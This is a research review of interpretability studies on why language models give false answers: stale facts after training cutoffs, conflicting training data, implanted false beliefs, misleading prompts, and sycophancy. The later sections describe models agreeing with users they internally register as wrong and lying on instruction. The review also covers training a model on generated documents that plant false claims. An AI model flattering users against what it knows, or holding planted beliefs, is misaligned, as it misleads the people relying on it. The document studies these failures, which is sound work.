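A simpler explanation for the drift probe is that it detects how often a post changes hands. Football clubs replace their coaches far more often than companies change owners, and anyone could use this to guess which facts are out of date. Elbadry and colleagues built a baseline that makes such guesses without looking inside the model:

s = 1 − exp[−ρ(t − c)]

Here ρ is the number of changes per year before the cutoff, t is the year in the question and c is the cutoff. For a question about a date two years after the cutoff, the score is 0.63 for a club that changed coach six times in the 12 years before the cutoff (ρ = 0.5), and 0.15 for a company that changed owner once in those 12 years.

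This baseline reached an AUROC of 0.709, better than every method based on errors or uncertainty. The drift probe reached 0.905 on the same questions and also scored higher than the baseline within each of the four kinds of fact. For the 8 percent of questions about facts with no recorded change before the cutoff, the baseline can do no better than chance (0.500), but the probe reached 0.777. The historical rate of change therefore explains only part of the probe's success.

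The baseline is crude, though, because it assumes a constant rate and leaves out elections, term limits and how long the current holder has served. Wolf was in his second term in 2022 and could not run again, so a model could have learned before its cutoff that Pennsylvania would have a new governor in 2023. A baseline that used such information might close more of the gap.

Models do represent a broader distinction between facts that can change, such as a player's team, and facts that can't. Fierro, Garneau and colleagues (2024), in *MuLan*, trained probes to separate the two. On relations that the probes had not trained on, their accuracy was mostly between 0.74 and 0.89 across six models of about 7 billion parameters, compared with 0.60 to 0.64 for a classifier that saw only the wording of the prompts. All four relations in Elbadry and colleagues' main dataset are changeable, so this distinction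 alone would not be enough to predict drift, but a finer version might be.

Familiarity explains the probe's performance less well. Elbadry and colleagues counted how often each fact's holders appeared near a date or a word such as "former" in Dolma, a large public collection of training text, and divided the facts into four groups by this count. The probe's AUROC rose from 0.782 in the group with the fewest mentions to 0.945 in the group with the most. A probe that only separated familiar facts from obscure ones should have done poorly within each group.

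The probe could be useful regardless of what it measures. In a simulation that checked 20 percent of answers against Wikidata, choosing answers by drift score caught 63 percent of the stale facts, compared with 49 percent for the change-rate baseline and 29 percent for a correctness probe.

### Comparing models with different cutoffs

If the drift signal depends on what a particular model has learned, it should differ between two models with different cutoffs when they are asked about facts that changed between those cutoffs. Elbadry and colleagues tested pairs of such models, giving both the same prompts about these facts and reading each model with its own drift probe. The model with the earlier cutoff scored higher on 97.5 to 99.8 percent of the questions, even though some cutoffs were only three months apart. The researchers conclude that fixed properties of the question cannot explain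 the scores.

The inputs were identical, but each probe was trained on its own model's labels. Those labels disagree about exactly these facts, which count as drifted for the earlier model and unchanged for the later one. Even if the hidden states encoded only which fact the question was about, two probes trained on these facts would give them opposite scores because they had learned opposite labels.

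The comparison may have included facts from the probes' training data. One pair of models has 985 matched questions, but a fifth of the whole dataset is only about 700, so unless the scores came from cross-validation, many of the questions must concern those facts. The near-perfect results would then partly reflect memorised labels. The AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.93 come from held-out facts, so they aren't affected, but this possibility makes the comparison much weaker evidence that the signal is specific to each model.

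A better version would use only held-out facts and include some that changed after both cutoffs. If the probes track each model's own knowledge, both models should score high on those facts. If the earlier model still scored higher on them, the difference would have to come from something else, such as the scales of the two probes.

The cutoffs are also uncertain. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) notes that a model's knowledge can extend a few months past its stated cutoff, that Mistral reports no cutoff, and that only the release date is a strict upper limit. Elbadry and colleagues use September 2023, the month of release, as the cutoff for their Mistral model. *LLMLagBench* (2025) found large disagreements for other models. For Claude Sonnet 4, the developer gives January 2025, the model gave April 2024, and the benchmark detected breaks in its knowledge at February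 2023 and December 2024.

Errors in the stated cutoff dates seem to do limited damage to the drift probe. Elbadry and colleagues discarded every training fact whose label would change if the cutoff were off by up to 12 months. The probe's AUROC fell only from 0.882 to 0.840, although the test labels still relied on the stated dates.

### Signs of a change the model never saw

A model cannot store an event that happened after its training data ends, but it can store evidence that a change is likely, such as a fixed term, a high turnover of coaches or an agreed takeover. If the data runs past the stated cutoff, it may also include a few early reports of the change. In all these cases, a probe could predict drift without the model representing its own answer as outdated. The large share of confabulations supports this interpretation, because a model that cannot name the former holder can hardly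 represent that holder as outdated.

Another possible source is a trace of when the model learned something. In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on six sets of facts about people with invented names, one set after another. The average hidden states for the six sets lay along a line in the order of training. A probe could distinguish names in the earliest set from names in the latest with over 90 percent accuracy, including names the probe had not trained on. Accuracy fell to chance when the researchers shuffled the labels, skipped the training or mixed the sets from the start.

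The trace persisted after 30 more passes through all six sets mixed together, with probe accuracy still around 63 percent. This later training did not reward the model for keeping the trace, so it is a good example of how a hidden state can hold information with no obvious use. Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained the model to report, with about 80 percent accuracy, which of two stages a name came from, but they do not claim that models use the signal in ordinary answers.

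It is also unclear how much the trace could reveal about dates. The trace reflects when the model encountered a fact in training, not when the fact became true. If developers shuffle their training text, the model sees articles from 2015 and 2022 mixed together. The trace would be most useful for facts the model learned in a later round of training on newer documents.

### How a date selects an answer

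When a question includes a date, the model has to combine the date with what it recalls about the subject. *PRISM Edit* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) traced this in Llama-3-8B-Instruct with 500 facts that the model answered correctly. In the early layers, the hidden state at the subject's last token was almost the same whichever date the prompt gave, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.97. Attention carried information about the date to the last token of the prompt, mostly around layers 10 to 15, and information about the subject arrived there at about layer 16. The date affected the answer only in later layers. The same recalled information about a country can therefore lead to its former or its current president, depending on the date.

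The route that information about the year takes through the network depends on the model. Elbadry and colleagues took pairs of prompts that differed only in the year and copied hidden states from one to the other. In Llama-2 and Mistral, copying the state at the subject's last token had a strong effect, so information about the year had already reached that token. In Llama-3.1, Qwen-2.5 and both Gemma models, copying at the subject had almost no effect, and the effect appeared at the last token of the prompt. This matches what Huang and colleagues found in a closely related Llama model.

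Park, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Does Time Have Its Place?*, identified attention heads that mattered for dated facts but not for timeless ones. Turning off two of them in Llama-2 lowered the average probability of the correct dated answer from 29.7 to 25.6 percent, and turning off one in Phi-3-mini lowered it from 35.4 to 26.0 percent. Timeless facts changed by less than one point. For South Korean presidents, the probability of a wrong name rose most around the years when the presidency changed. The drops for dated facts are modest, so other components must carry much of the information.

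MLP layers also contribute. *Identifying Temporal Features within Transcoders for Time Sensitive Factual Recall* (Govindan, Pagnucco and Song, 2026) reports features in Gemma 2 2B that respond to any year, features for particular years, and features that link a period to its events, such as the coronavirus pandemic. Inverting 31 of the general year features moved the model from dated answers towards answers about the most recent case. Changing 31 random features barely affected the balance between the two.

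### What year it is

A model has to assume a date when a question doesn't give one, and models appear to have more than one notion of the present. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) measured one of them through verb tense. A model should continue "In 1960 there" with "was", and use "will" if the year is far in the future. In 13 base models, the year at which the present or future tense became more likely than the past was on average within 0.85 years of the training cutoff.

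The other notion is the year a model gives when asked directly, which it acquires during chat training. In a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, van Adrichem and colleagues found that the choice of tense depended on a single direction at the year's last token, much like the recall of a fact. They found no consistent pathway for the stated year. Changing one year also had little effect on the other. In a 1-billion-parameter version trained with dated instructions, putting a new year in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to a model) changed the stated year correctly in 94.6 percent of cases and the year implied by tense in only 1.7 percent. Editing the weights could shift either year, but no edit shifted both.

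A model may state the right date but recall facts as if it were still the period its training data covers, which could contribute to stale answers. The experiments do not test this directly, and tense is a narrow measure. In some larger models, a new date in the prompt did change the tense in up to half of the cases.

### Old answers from models that have the new one

*Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) tested four open base models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on offices that had changed hands, focusing on cases where a model could produce the newer name but favored the older one. Adding a date to the prompt recovered the newer name in 61 to 81 percent of these cases, and replacing the hidden state at a single upper layer switched the answer in 72 to 85 percent. The models seem to store both names but select the wrong one. These failures are hard to detect from outside, since automatic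 detection reached AUROCs of only 0.47 to 0.66.

Much stronger models show the same behaviour. *ViAdminShift* (Phan and Nguyen, 2026) tested 67 models on Vietnam's reform of July 2025, which reduced 63 provinces to 34. At least 20 models knew about the reform, in that they usually gave the new province for an old address when the question mentioned the reform. Without a hint, 14 of those 20 gave the new province alone in at most 11 percent of their answers. Giving the models only a date, which contains no information about the reform, raised this to as much as 100 percent. Claude Opus 5.5, one of the better models on this test, gave the new province alone 52 percent of the time without a hint.

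A model may give an outdated answer because the question contains an outdated address. When Phan and Nguyen used the new names of local districts instead, Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 put the new province first in 85 to 93 percent of their answers. A DeepSeek model still gave the old province for 82 percent of the new names that had also existed before the reform, so the wording of the question does not fully explain its outdated answers.

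The position of the date mattered too. With step-by-step reasoning turned off and today's date in the system prompt, 10 of 12 models gave only the old province 68 to 100 percent of the time. With reasoning turned on and "as of" followed by the date in the question itself, seven of eight models never gave only the old province. This resembles the split that van Adrichem and colleagues found between the year a model states and the year it assumes. But Phan and Nguyen measured only the models' answers, so it is unknown whether the same internal split is responsible.

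## Contradictory and mistaken training data

Training text can lead a model to a false answer in two ways. When sources disagree, the model can learn competing answers to the same question. When most sources agree on something false, it can learn a common misconception. A user can't tell which has happened from a single wrong answer, but the two cases should look different inside the model. Competing answers should leave some sign of the conflict, whereas a misconception has no strong alternative, so the model may recall it just as it recalls a true fact.

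Sources often disagree. *Conflicts in Texts* (Liu and Roth, 2025) cites a finding that 25 percent of unambiguous factual questions typed into Google bring up conflicting evidence. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) summarises a standard way of classifying such conflicts by where the contradiction lies. It can be between two documents in the prompt, between a document and the model's weights, or within the weights themselves, which is called an intra-memory conflict. Removing the documents from the prompt eliminates the first two kinds but not intra-memory conflicts.

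### Facts with more than one answer

In *DYNAMICQA*, Marjanović, Yu and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to measure intra-memory conflict on real facts. Their dataset has 2,500 questions about static facts, 2,495 about changing facts and 694 about disputed ones. They counted a fact as changing if editors had altered it more than once in Wikidata, and found disputed facts by looking for edits that other editors had reversed on controversial Wikipedia pages.

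One study tested the prediction that a model's answers vary more when its training data contains several versions of a fact. The researchers sampled ten answers per question from three models of about 7 billion parameters each and measured semantic entropy, which is higher when the answers differ more in meaning. Only Mistral's scores followed the predicted order, averaging 11.5 for static facts, 11.7 for changing ones and 12.4 for disputed ones. In Llama-2, changing facts scored slightly lower than static ones, and in Qwen2, disputed facts scored about the same as static ones. The models also answered only 7 to 13 percent of the static and changing questions correctly without help, so missing knowledge probably caused much of the variation.

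The difference was clearer when Marjanović and colleagues gave the models a text containing an answer. The models switched to that answer for 61 to 78 percent of static facts but only 45 to 61 percent of changing ones, with disputed facts in between. The number of Wikidata edits was the best predictor of whether Llama-2 would switch to the text's answer, although all the predictors together explained only about 14 percent of the variation. These results measure outputs, so they can't show how a model handles two stored versions of a fact.

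### One person, two universities

Pham and colleagues controlled what the models had learned by inventing the facts. They wrote short biographies of 2,000 fictional people, and a second biography for 1,000 of them with a different university or employer. Niels Cavalli, for example, attends the University of Ukopnwm in one biography and the University of Ohfgrgr in the other. They trained four open models of 1.2 to 4 billion parameters on all 3,000 biographies, and a matched copy of each model on only the original 2,000.

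The models trained on the contradictions learned both versions. GPT-2 XL gave the two competing names average probabilities of 43 and 41 percent, while the matched copies gave the one name they had learned 60 to 66 percent. Across five wordings of the prompt, the models produced both names at least once for 49 to 69 percent of the people.

To find where the conflict appears, Pham and colleagues applied the logit lens at each layer and measured the entropy of the predicted next token. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, entropy fell at the same rate in both versions of the model until layer 40. After that it kept falling towards 0 in the matched copy but rose towards 1 in the conflicted model. For comparison, an even split between two names has an entropy of 1 bit:

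−(½ log₂ ½ + ½ log₂ ½) = 1

The other three models followed a similar pattern. The two versions had to differ by the end because only one had two names to choose from, so the informative result is how late they diverged. Pham and colleagues infer that a model settles on a prediction early and that the contradictory knowledge appears only in the last few layers. But average entropy doesn't show which token was most probable, and the logit lens can miss information that earlier layers hold in a different format. The second name may have been present well before layer 40 without yet affecting the readout.

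### Copying activations between two models

The matched copies also made it possible to test which components decide between the two names. The method, cross-model activation patching, works like this for Cavalli:

1. Give both models the same prompt, ending in "University of". The conflicted model answers "Ohfgrgr" and the matched copy, which never saw that version, answers "Ukopnwm".
2. Save the output of one attention layer in the matched copy, at the last token of the prompt.
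3. Run the conflicted model again, replace the output of the same layer at the same token with the saved one, and let the later layers continue from there.
4. Count a success if the conflicted model now answers "Ukopnwm".

Ordinary patching would have to take the saved output from a prompt about somebody else who attended Ukopnwm, which would also bring in information about that person. Cross-model patching avoids this but requires the two models to encode information in the same way. For people with only one biography, both models in three of the pairs always had the same most probable answer. The two versions of GPT-2 XL had the same one only 86 percent of the time, so the results for that pair are less reliable.

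Pham and colleagues repeated the experiment with real entities by training models on texts from DynamicQA and contradictory versions of some of them. They also tried patching 30 attention heads chosen from several layers instead of one whole layer. The table shows how often each kind of patch switched the model's answer to the other version's.

| Model | Best layer, invented people | Best layer, real entities | 30 heads, invented people | 30 heads, real entities |
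|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 21.4% | 14.1% | 68.1% | 47.8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 61.9% | 42.5% | 80.5% | 52.6% |
| OPT-2.7B | 66.5% | 30.3% | 97.8% | 61.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 58.6% | 27.4% | 92.1% | 35.4% |

The best layer was always among the last few. Patching worked less well on real entities. Pham and colleagues attribute this to uncontrolled mentions of both answers in the models' original training data. Because of those mentions, the "clean" copy may already have contained a conflict about a real entity before the experiment began, so the weaker result doesn't show that models handle real conflicts by a different mechanism.

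Pham and colleagues looked for attention heads that settle conflicts whatever the subject. They selected heads that ranked among the top 30 in at least half of the conflicts. Patching these heads changed 5 to 52 percent of answers about invented people and 3 to 29 percent of answers about real entities. They found no evidence of universal heads for resolving conflicts. The results support this conclusion better for GPT-2 XL, where patching the heads changed 5 percent of answers about invented people, than for Qwen, where it changed 52 percent, not far below the 59 percent changed by patching its best whole layer. The search also left out the MLP layers.

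They suggest instead that separate circuits recall the two names and that the stronger signal determines the answer. Amplifying the heads that most favoured the other name changed the answer for 84 to 99 percent of the invented people. But the circuits can't be entirely separate, because most of the top 30 heads promoted both names, and only 7 to 14 remained on average after the researchers removed the shared ones. On this evidence, conflicting data causes wrong answers through ordinary recall, when the signal for the wrong name is stronger.

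### Errors that training filters out

A model trained on contradictory data can still favor one answer over the other. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small models from scratch on 5,000 mathematics problems, each appearing once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one version of the data, the wrong solutions contained random errors. In another, they followed one false rule for each type of problem.

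It is easy to overestimate a model's preference for the truth in such a test. Suppose an error can take ten forms. A model that only reproduced the frequencies in its training data could give the correct solution 50 percent and each wrong form 5 percent. The correct solution would then beat any single wrong one, although the model had no preference for being right. Krestnikov therefore compared the correct solution with all the possible wrong ones together:

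share = P(correct) / [P(correct) + sum of P(wrong) over all wrong forms]

A 50 percent share for the correct answer means no preference. A model with 86 million parameters reached 59 percent when the errors were random. When the errors followed a consistent false rule, the share was 44 to 49 percent across four model sizes, and it fell below 50 largely because the false solutions were slightly shorter. Consistency doesn't always eliminate the preference for the correct answer, though. The share was about 56 percent under one other false rule, which altered only the first multiplication in a solution.

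Krestnikov measured only the models' outputs, and false rules of arithmetic are a rough substitute for false beliefs about the world. Still, the results suggest why misconceptions are harder for a model to discard than scattered mistakes. If a hundred writers each give a different wrong date, no single wrong date gets much support, but if they all copy the same one, a model can learn it as readily as the right date, or instead of it.

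### Why a misconception may look like a true fact

A model learns to predict its training text, which has no labels to distinguish true sentences from widely repeated false ones. If most sources gave Sydney as the capital of Australia, the model's usual recall process would produce "Sydney" as readily as it now produces "Canberra".

The model's internal signal for truth might treat the misconception as true as well. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, built a one-layer transformer to study how such a signal could arise. Each training example contained two subjects with an attribute for each, and the attributes were either both correct or both random. "Correct" here just meant the attribute that usually appeared with that subject. The model first memorised the usual attributes and then learned to compare them with the text,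 roughly as follows:

signal = answer recalled from memory − answer in the text

The two answers cancel out if they match; otherwise both remain and the hidden state is larger. A rescaling step turns this difference in size into a direction that a linear probe can detect. In a model with this mechanism, a misconception that dominated the training data would also cancel out, and the probe would score it as true. Ravfogel and colleagues present this as only one way a truth direction could form, so larger models may work differently.

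Experiments on a much larger model gave similar results. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 generated documents that agreed on a false claim, such as that cakes usually bake at 450 °F. Plausible claims came to resemble genuine knowledge, both in the model's behaviour and on truth probes. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) used another way of reading internal states. It found that the internal signal of falsehood was no stronger for the implanted claim in a model trained like this than for a true fact that a model honestly recalled. The researchers planted these documents deliberately, but an honest mistake that many authors repeated would affect training in the same way.

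Claims that contradicted basic knowledge were an exception. For example, when Slocum and colleagues trained the model to accept that gravity follows an inverse cube law, the claim was easier to dislodge. The model's internal states for claims of this kind also differed from those for genuine knowledge. A misconception may therefore be detectable in the model's internal states if it contradicts enough of what the model has learned elsewhere.

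### What probes do with widely believed falsehoods

Probes can often separate common misconceptions from the truth. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, tested this on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions that people often answer wrongly because of a false belief. They fed correct and incorrect answers to 11 models of up to 14 billion parameters and trained a probe on the hidden state at the end of each answer. The probes' AUROC ranged from 0.80 to 0.97. Measures based on the output, such as semantic entropy, reached only 0.44 to 0.64 in the four models where they were tested. Steering Qwen2-7B along the probe's direction lowered its error rate from 56 to 52 percent.

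The wording of the answers accounts for some of this. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) trained a classifier on six surface features of TruthfulQA's answers, such as length and number of negations, and it separated correct from incorrect answers with an AUROC of 0.715. Negation mattered most, because correcting a misconception often means denying something. Cho and colleagues ruled out length as an explanation and tested paraphrases, but did not address negation. Most of their probes did much better than 0.715, so wording is unlikely to explain the whole result. Probes trained only on TruthfulQA also transferred poorly, with average AUROCs of 0.39 to 0.66 on three other datasets.

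Reliable sources have also corrected the misconceptions in TruthfulQA, so models have probably learned many of the corrections along with the myths. *Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths* (2025) tested language models on 50 myths from earlier studies of people and found that people were more likely to accept them. A model that has learned both a myth and its correction has an intra-memory conflict. A probe that favours the correction could be detecting that it is true or only that it has better support in the training data.

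Abandoned beliefs also make it hard to tell whether a probe tracks truth or what the training data mostly says. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) compared false claims that people in a historical figure's time would have accepted, such as that light travels through a "luminiferous aether", with false claims on similar topics that they would have rejected. In Llama 3.3 70B, a truth probe gave the once-accepted falsehoods an average score of −1.10 and the other falsehoods −0.97, compared with +0.41 for true claims. Past acceptance therefore didn't make the probe score falsehoods as true. But modern writing about the aether mostly describes it as a refuted theory, so a probe that tracked the training data would give the same result.

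A second probe distinguished the once-accepted falsehoods from the others with 95 percent accuracy, and its direction was nearly orthogonal to the truth probe's (cosine −0.003). Hidden states apparently contain information about what people used to believe, but the probe may have relied partly on style, because another model wrote the two sets of claims from different instructions.

Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their truth probes may track how likely a statement is to appear in text. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) had already noted that simple, uncontroversial statements can't separate truth from common belief. It also found that steering along a direction trained on likely and unlikely text worked surprisingly well, though not as well as steering along a truth direction. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) describes similar criticism from other researchers. Some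 newer tests avoid the problem without resolving it. For example, *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) discards every question that the model answers wrongly by default, which excludes the model's misconceptions from the test.

The best evidence on this point is still the implanting experiment, because it changed the training text but not the facts. For plausible claims, the probes' output matched the training text rather than the facts. Testing natural misconceptions would require falsehoods that nobody had corrected in the training data, but researchers can't label a falsehood that nobody has corrected. One solution would be to test an older model on claims that scientists refuted only after its training cutoff.

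### Contradictions that a date resolves

A corpus that spans several years contains conflicting statements about who holds each office that changed hands. Text up to 2024 probably includes descriptions of both Tom Wolf and Josh Shapiro as the governor of Pennsylvania, much as the training data in the biography experiment gave two universities for Niels Cavalli. An answer can therefore be both outdated and the result of an intra-memory conflict, as "Tuchel" could be for the coach of PSG.

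If the training text ends before Wolf left office, nearly all of it agrees that he holds the office, and an outdated answer is more like a misconception. Elbadry and colleagues call such an answer obsolete-current. If Wolf had already left by the cutoff, they call it an anachronism, or a stale recall if the office has changed hands again since the cutoff. If the account above is right, anachronisms and stale recalls should show a late rise in uncertainty when the model has learned both names, while obsolete-current answers should look like ordinary recall. Elbadry and colleagues' data could test this, but they mainly compared stale recalls with confabulations.

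A date can settle a question about a fact that has changed, but not one about a fact that is disputed. Adding a year to a question about a governor should therefore help the model choose, and it did recover the newer name in most of the cases that *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* examined. A year should make little difference to a dispute about how many people died in a battle, but naming a source might. Disabling the attention heads that carry information about dates should therefore disrupt the model's choice between governors but not its choice between casualty figures. If disabling the components that carry information about sources had the reverse effect, stale and disputed answers would show a double dissociation.

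No published study appears to have tested this. Marjanović and colleagues separated changing facts from disputed ones but measured only outputs. Pham and colleagues examined internal states but mixed different types of real facts. The competition between office-holders that Elbadry and colleagues described also appeared in correct and invented answers, so it can't identify a stale answer. Their drift probe kept 91 percent of its advantage over chance when they removed words about time from the prompt, so it might respond to any fact with several candidate answers, including a disputed one.

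The fictional biographies would allow a cleaner test of whether stale and contradictory answers share a mechanism. Half of the contradictory pairs could include dates, so that Cavalli moves from one university to the other in a particular year. The other half would stay undated, with each version appearing equally often. If the same attention heads carried the competing names in both halves, and a year in the prompt resolved only the dated conflicts, the two kinds of answer would share a mechanism and differ in the information available to resolve them.

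## Falsehoods induced by users, instructions or planted data

A misleading passage, an insistent user or an instruction to lie can also lead a trained model to state a falsehood. In each case the model may still have the right answer stored in its weights, and over-compliance, a general tendency to go along with the prompt, could cause all three. A false fact planted through training is different, because it may have replaced or outweighed the right answer.

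### Misleading text against memory

Researchers study misleading text with prompts that contradict a well-known fact, such as one that states that the capital of Poland is London and then asks for Poland's capital. The model can answer "Warsaw" from memory or repeat "London" from the prompt. *Memory vs. Context?* ran 47,299 such prompts about capitals on 31 open models of up to 32 billion parameters, and tested five other kinds of fact. Larger models answered from memory more often. The rank correlation between a model's size and its share of memorised answers was 0.48 for capitals and 0.80 for the sports that athletes play. This is partly because larger models know more facts. The smaller Pythia models and GPT-2 could name almost none of the book authors even without a misleading sentence, so they rarely had a memorised answer to give.

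Replacing the single false sentence with a coherent passage of about 120 tokens made every model more likely to give the false answer, by a median of 19 percentage points. Other changes had less predictable effects. Rewording the question changed Qwen3-14B's share of memorised answers by as much as 95 points. Adding 128 tokens about plant cells between the false claim and the question raised the share of false answers from 29 to 93 percent in Pythia 2.8B, but lowered it by up to 28 points in Qwen3 models and 39 points in Ministral models. Models therefore don't follow false claims in their prompts at a fixed rate, and a result from one template may not hold for another.

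Earlier researchers divided attention heads into "memory heads", which promote the stored answer, and "context heads", which promote the answer in the prompt. Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, found that heads don't keep these roles. They turned off individual heads in a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and measured how the probability of each answer changed.

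| Head turned off (layer, head) | False answer, single sentence | False answer, coherent passage | Memorised answer, coherent passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 0 | +18 | +4 | −3 |
| 15, 6 | +16 | +8 | −4 |
| 9, 3 | +13 | −17 | +9 |
| 13, 5 | +11 | −13 | +7 |

With a single false sentence, turning off any of these four heads made the false answer more likely, so all four had been suppressing it. With a coherent passage, the heads in layers 9 and 13 made the false answer more likely. A head's effect depends on the hidden states it reads, which change with a longer passage. For example, a head that moves information about Poland to the end of the prompt could carry "Warsaw" after the single sentence and "London" after the passage.

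This also makes the heads hard to control as a group. Given a coherent passage, turning off the most helpful head raised the probability of the memorised answer from 3 to 12 percent. Turning off the best three raised it to 24 percent, but turning off the best ten raised it to only 14 percent, probably because turning off each head changed the input to later heads.

Li and colleagues got better results by choosing heads whose effects were consistent across all types of conflict. They ran the model once to save those heads' outputs, then ran it again with scaled copies added. This almost completely reversed the model's preference for the text's answer, even with coherent passages. The right answer must still have been available while the model was giving the false one, so many of these falsehoods are errors despite knowledge.

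### A user with the wrong answer

A user's opinion can mislead a model even when it comes with no evidence. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, gave seven models of up to about 8 billion parameters multiple-choice questions from 57 academic subjects, with an opening such as "I believe the right answer is B". The user's answer was always wrong, but the models picked it 63.7 percent of the time on average. Claiming to be a beginner or an expert changed a model's rate by at most 4.4 percentage points. These rates include questions the models couldn't answer anyway, and a model guessing among four options would agree with the user 25 percent of the time.

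To see where the opinion took effect, Wang and colleagues used the logit lens to score the four options at each layer and rescaled the scores:

DS(x) = (l_x − l_min) / (l_max − l_min)

Here l_x is the score of option x, and l_min and l_max are the lowest and highest of the four scores. If the options score 2, 5, 1 and 3, their rescaled scores are 0.25, 1, 0 and 0.5. In Llama-3.1-8B, the correct option and the user's option scored about the same in the early layers. At around layers 16 to 19, the correct option moved ahead if the user had given no opinion, and the user's option moved ahead if the user had given one. Patching hidden states at the point where the scores separated reduced sycophancy.

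When the user's opinion was present, the model did not strongly favour the correct option at any stage. That seems to count against the idea that a sycophantic model has detected the user's mistake, but a model could detect that "Sydney" is wrong without starting to favour "Canberra".

### Heads that respond to wrong answers

Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, argues that models do detect the mistake. The evidence comes from twelve open models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters from five companies. In one set of prompts, a user states an answer to a trivia question and asks whether it is correct. In the other, the model has to judge whether a statement is true or false. The two sets use different questions, and both include right and wrong answers. Pandey scored each attention head by how much its output depended on whether the answer was wrong:

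importance = ‖W(v_wrong − v_right)‖

The v terms are the head's average internal values for wrong and right answers, W converts them into what the head adds to the hidden state, and the bars denote length. Pandey then compared the highest-scoring heads for the two tasks. In Gemma-2-2B, which has 208 heads, 13 of the top 15 were the same for both tasks, compared with about one expected by chance. Across the twelve models, the overlap ranged from 40 to 87 percent, with a median of 67 percent.

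Both scores compare wrong answers with right ones, not agreement with disagreement, so the overlap shows that many of the same heads respond to a wrong answer in both settings. It does not show that those heads determine whether the model agrees. In Gemma, the overlap fell from 13 heads to 5 when the comparison task no longer involved judging correctness.

Turning off the shared heads in Gemma-2-2B raised its rate of agreement with mistaken users from 28 to 81 percent, while its accuracy at judging statements went from 69 to 70 percent. The heads seem to help Gemma resist mistaken users, but it must have another way to judge statements, because its accuracy did not fall. The result would also fit if turning off the heads made the model agree more with all users, including those who are right.

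Results from other models were less consistent. Qwen3-8B agreed with every mistaken user before the intervention, and turning off its shared heads lowered agreement by 61 points, the opposite of the effect in Gemma. Its accuracy stayed at 50 percent, but that is chance level on true-or-false questions, so it could hardly have fallen further. In two 70-billion-parameter Llama models, replacing the shared heads' outputs with their averages had no clear effect on agreement, while removing the whole sycophancy direction from the hidden state raised agreement by 10.5 and 27 points. Pandey suggests that larger models have redundant pathways.

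The overlap also depends on how researchers rank the heads. When Pandey ranked them by activation patching instead, 10 of the top 15 heads were still in both groups in Gemma-2-2B, and 11 were in a small Qwen model. Only 3 were in Llama-3.1-8B, although the original score had put 21 of its top 32 heads in both groups.

Training can reduce sycophancy without removing the shared heads. Meta gave its 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 new chat training to produce Llama 3.3, and agreement with mistaken users fell from 39 to 3.5 percent. The number of shared heads among the top 72 fell only from 57 to 51.

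### One head, several directions

*Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues, 2026) reached an apparently different conclusion. It studied how models respond when a user replies to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right, are you sure?" Gemma-3-4B changed 41 percent of its correct answers to wrong ones, and Llama-3.2-3B changed 52 percent.

In Gemma, steering along a truth direction made the first and second answers more accurate but did not change how often the model abandoned correct answers. Steering along a sycophancy direction reduced these reversals with little effect on accuracy. This is close to a double dissociation between giving the right answer and sticking to it. The effect of sycophancy steering was modest, though. It lowered the reversal rate in Gemma from 41 to 34 percent, while random directions in the same heads raised it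 to 45 percent. In Llama, it lowered the rate from 52 to 25 percent, while random directions lowered it to 43 percent.

The truth and sycophancy directions had an average cosine of −0.22 within individual heads, and they shared about a third of their top 32 heads. Genadi and colleagues infer that the two behaviours have related but distinct mechanisms, whereas Pandey describes a shared circuit.

Both can be right, because a head can write along different directions depending on its input. Suppose a head's output changes by (3, 0) when a factual claim is wrong and by (0, 3) when the model disagrees with an opinion. Both changes have length 3, so the head gets the same score from Pandey's method on both tasks, even though the directions are perpendicular. When Pandey tested opinions, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza, many of the same heads ranked highly, but the opinion direction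 was nearly perpendicular to the one for factual correctness, with absolute cosines below 0.14. For factual sycophancy and false statements, the cosines were 0.43 to 0.81, so those two tasks share heads and, in part, directions.

The experiments also differ in what they compare. Pandey's sycophancy direction separates mistaken users from correct ones, while Genadi and colleagues' direction separates replies that give in from replies that hold firm. A model could have a strong signal that the user is wrong and still give in. The heads that Genadi and colleagues identified attended especially to the user's doubt and the model's own apologetic phrases, which suggests that they have more to do with the social exchange than with the fact in dispute.

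### What it means to register an error

Pandey concludes that sycophantic models "register the error and agree anyway". Here, "register" means that a model's internal activity differs, on average, between a user's wrong and right answers in roughly the way it differs between false and true statements. Pandey explicitly makes no claim about awareness or intent. As with truth probes, the signal might track how likely an answer is rather than whether it is true.

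An average can also hide what happens in the cases that matter. Gemma-2-2B resisted 72 percent of mistaken users. Suppose its error signal had a strength of 1 whenever it resisted and 0.1 whenever it agreed. The average would be

0.72 × 1 + 0.28 × 0.1 ≈ 0.75

The average looks strong even though the model's internal states barely reflected the errors it agreed with. Qwen3-8B is more informative because it agreed with every mistaken user in Pandey's test. Its internal states still differed between wrong and right answers, enough for a probe trained on the sycophancy prompts to recognise false statements. In that model, at least, information about the error was present while it agreed.

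### Lying on instruction

A model instructed to lie has to produce a falsehood to comply, so the falsehood need not come from a lack of knowledge. Pandey ranked heads for this task in seven models. Their overlap with the sycophancy heads was 25 to 74 percent, with a median of 36 percent, well below the overlap for judging statements.

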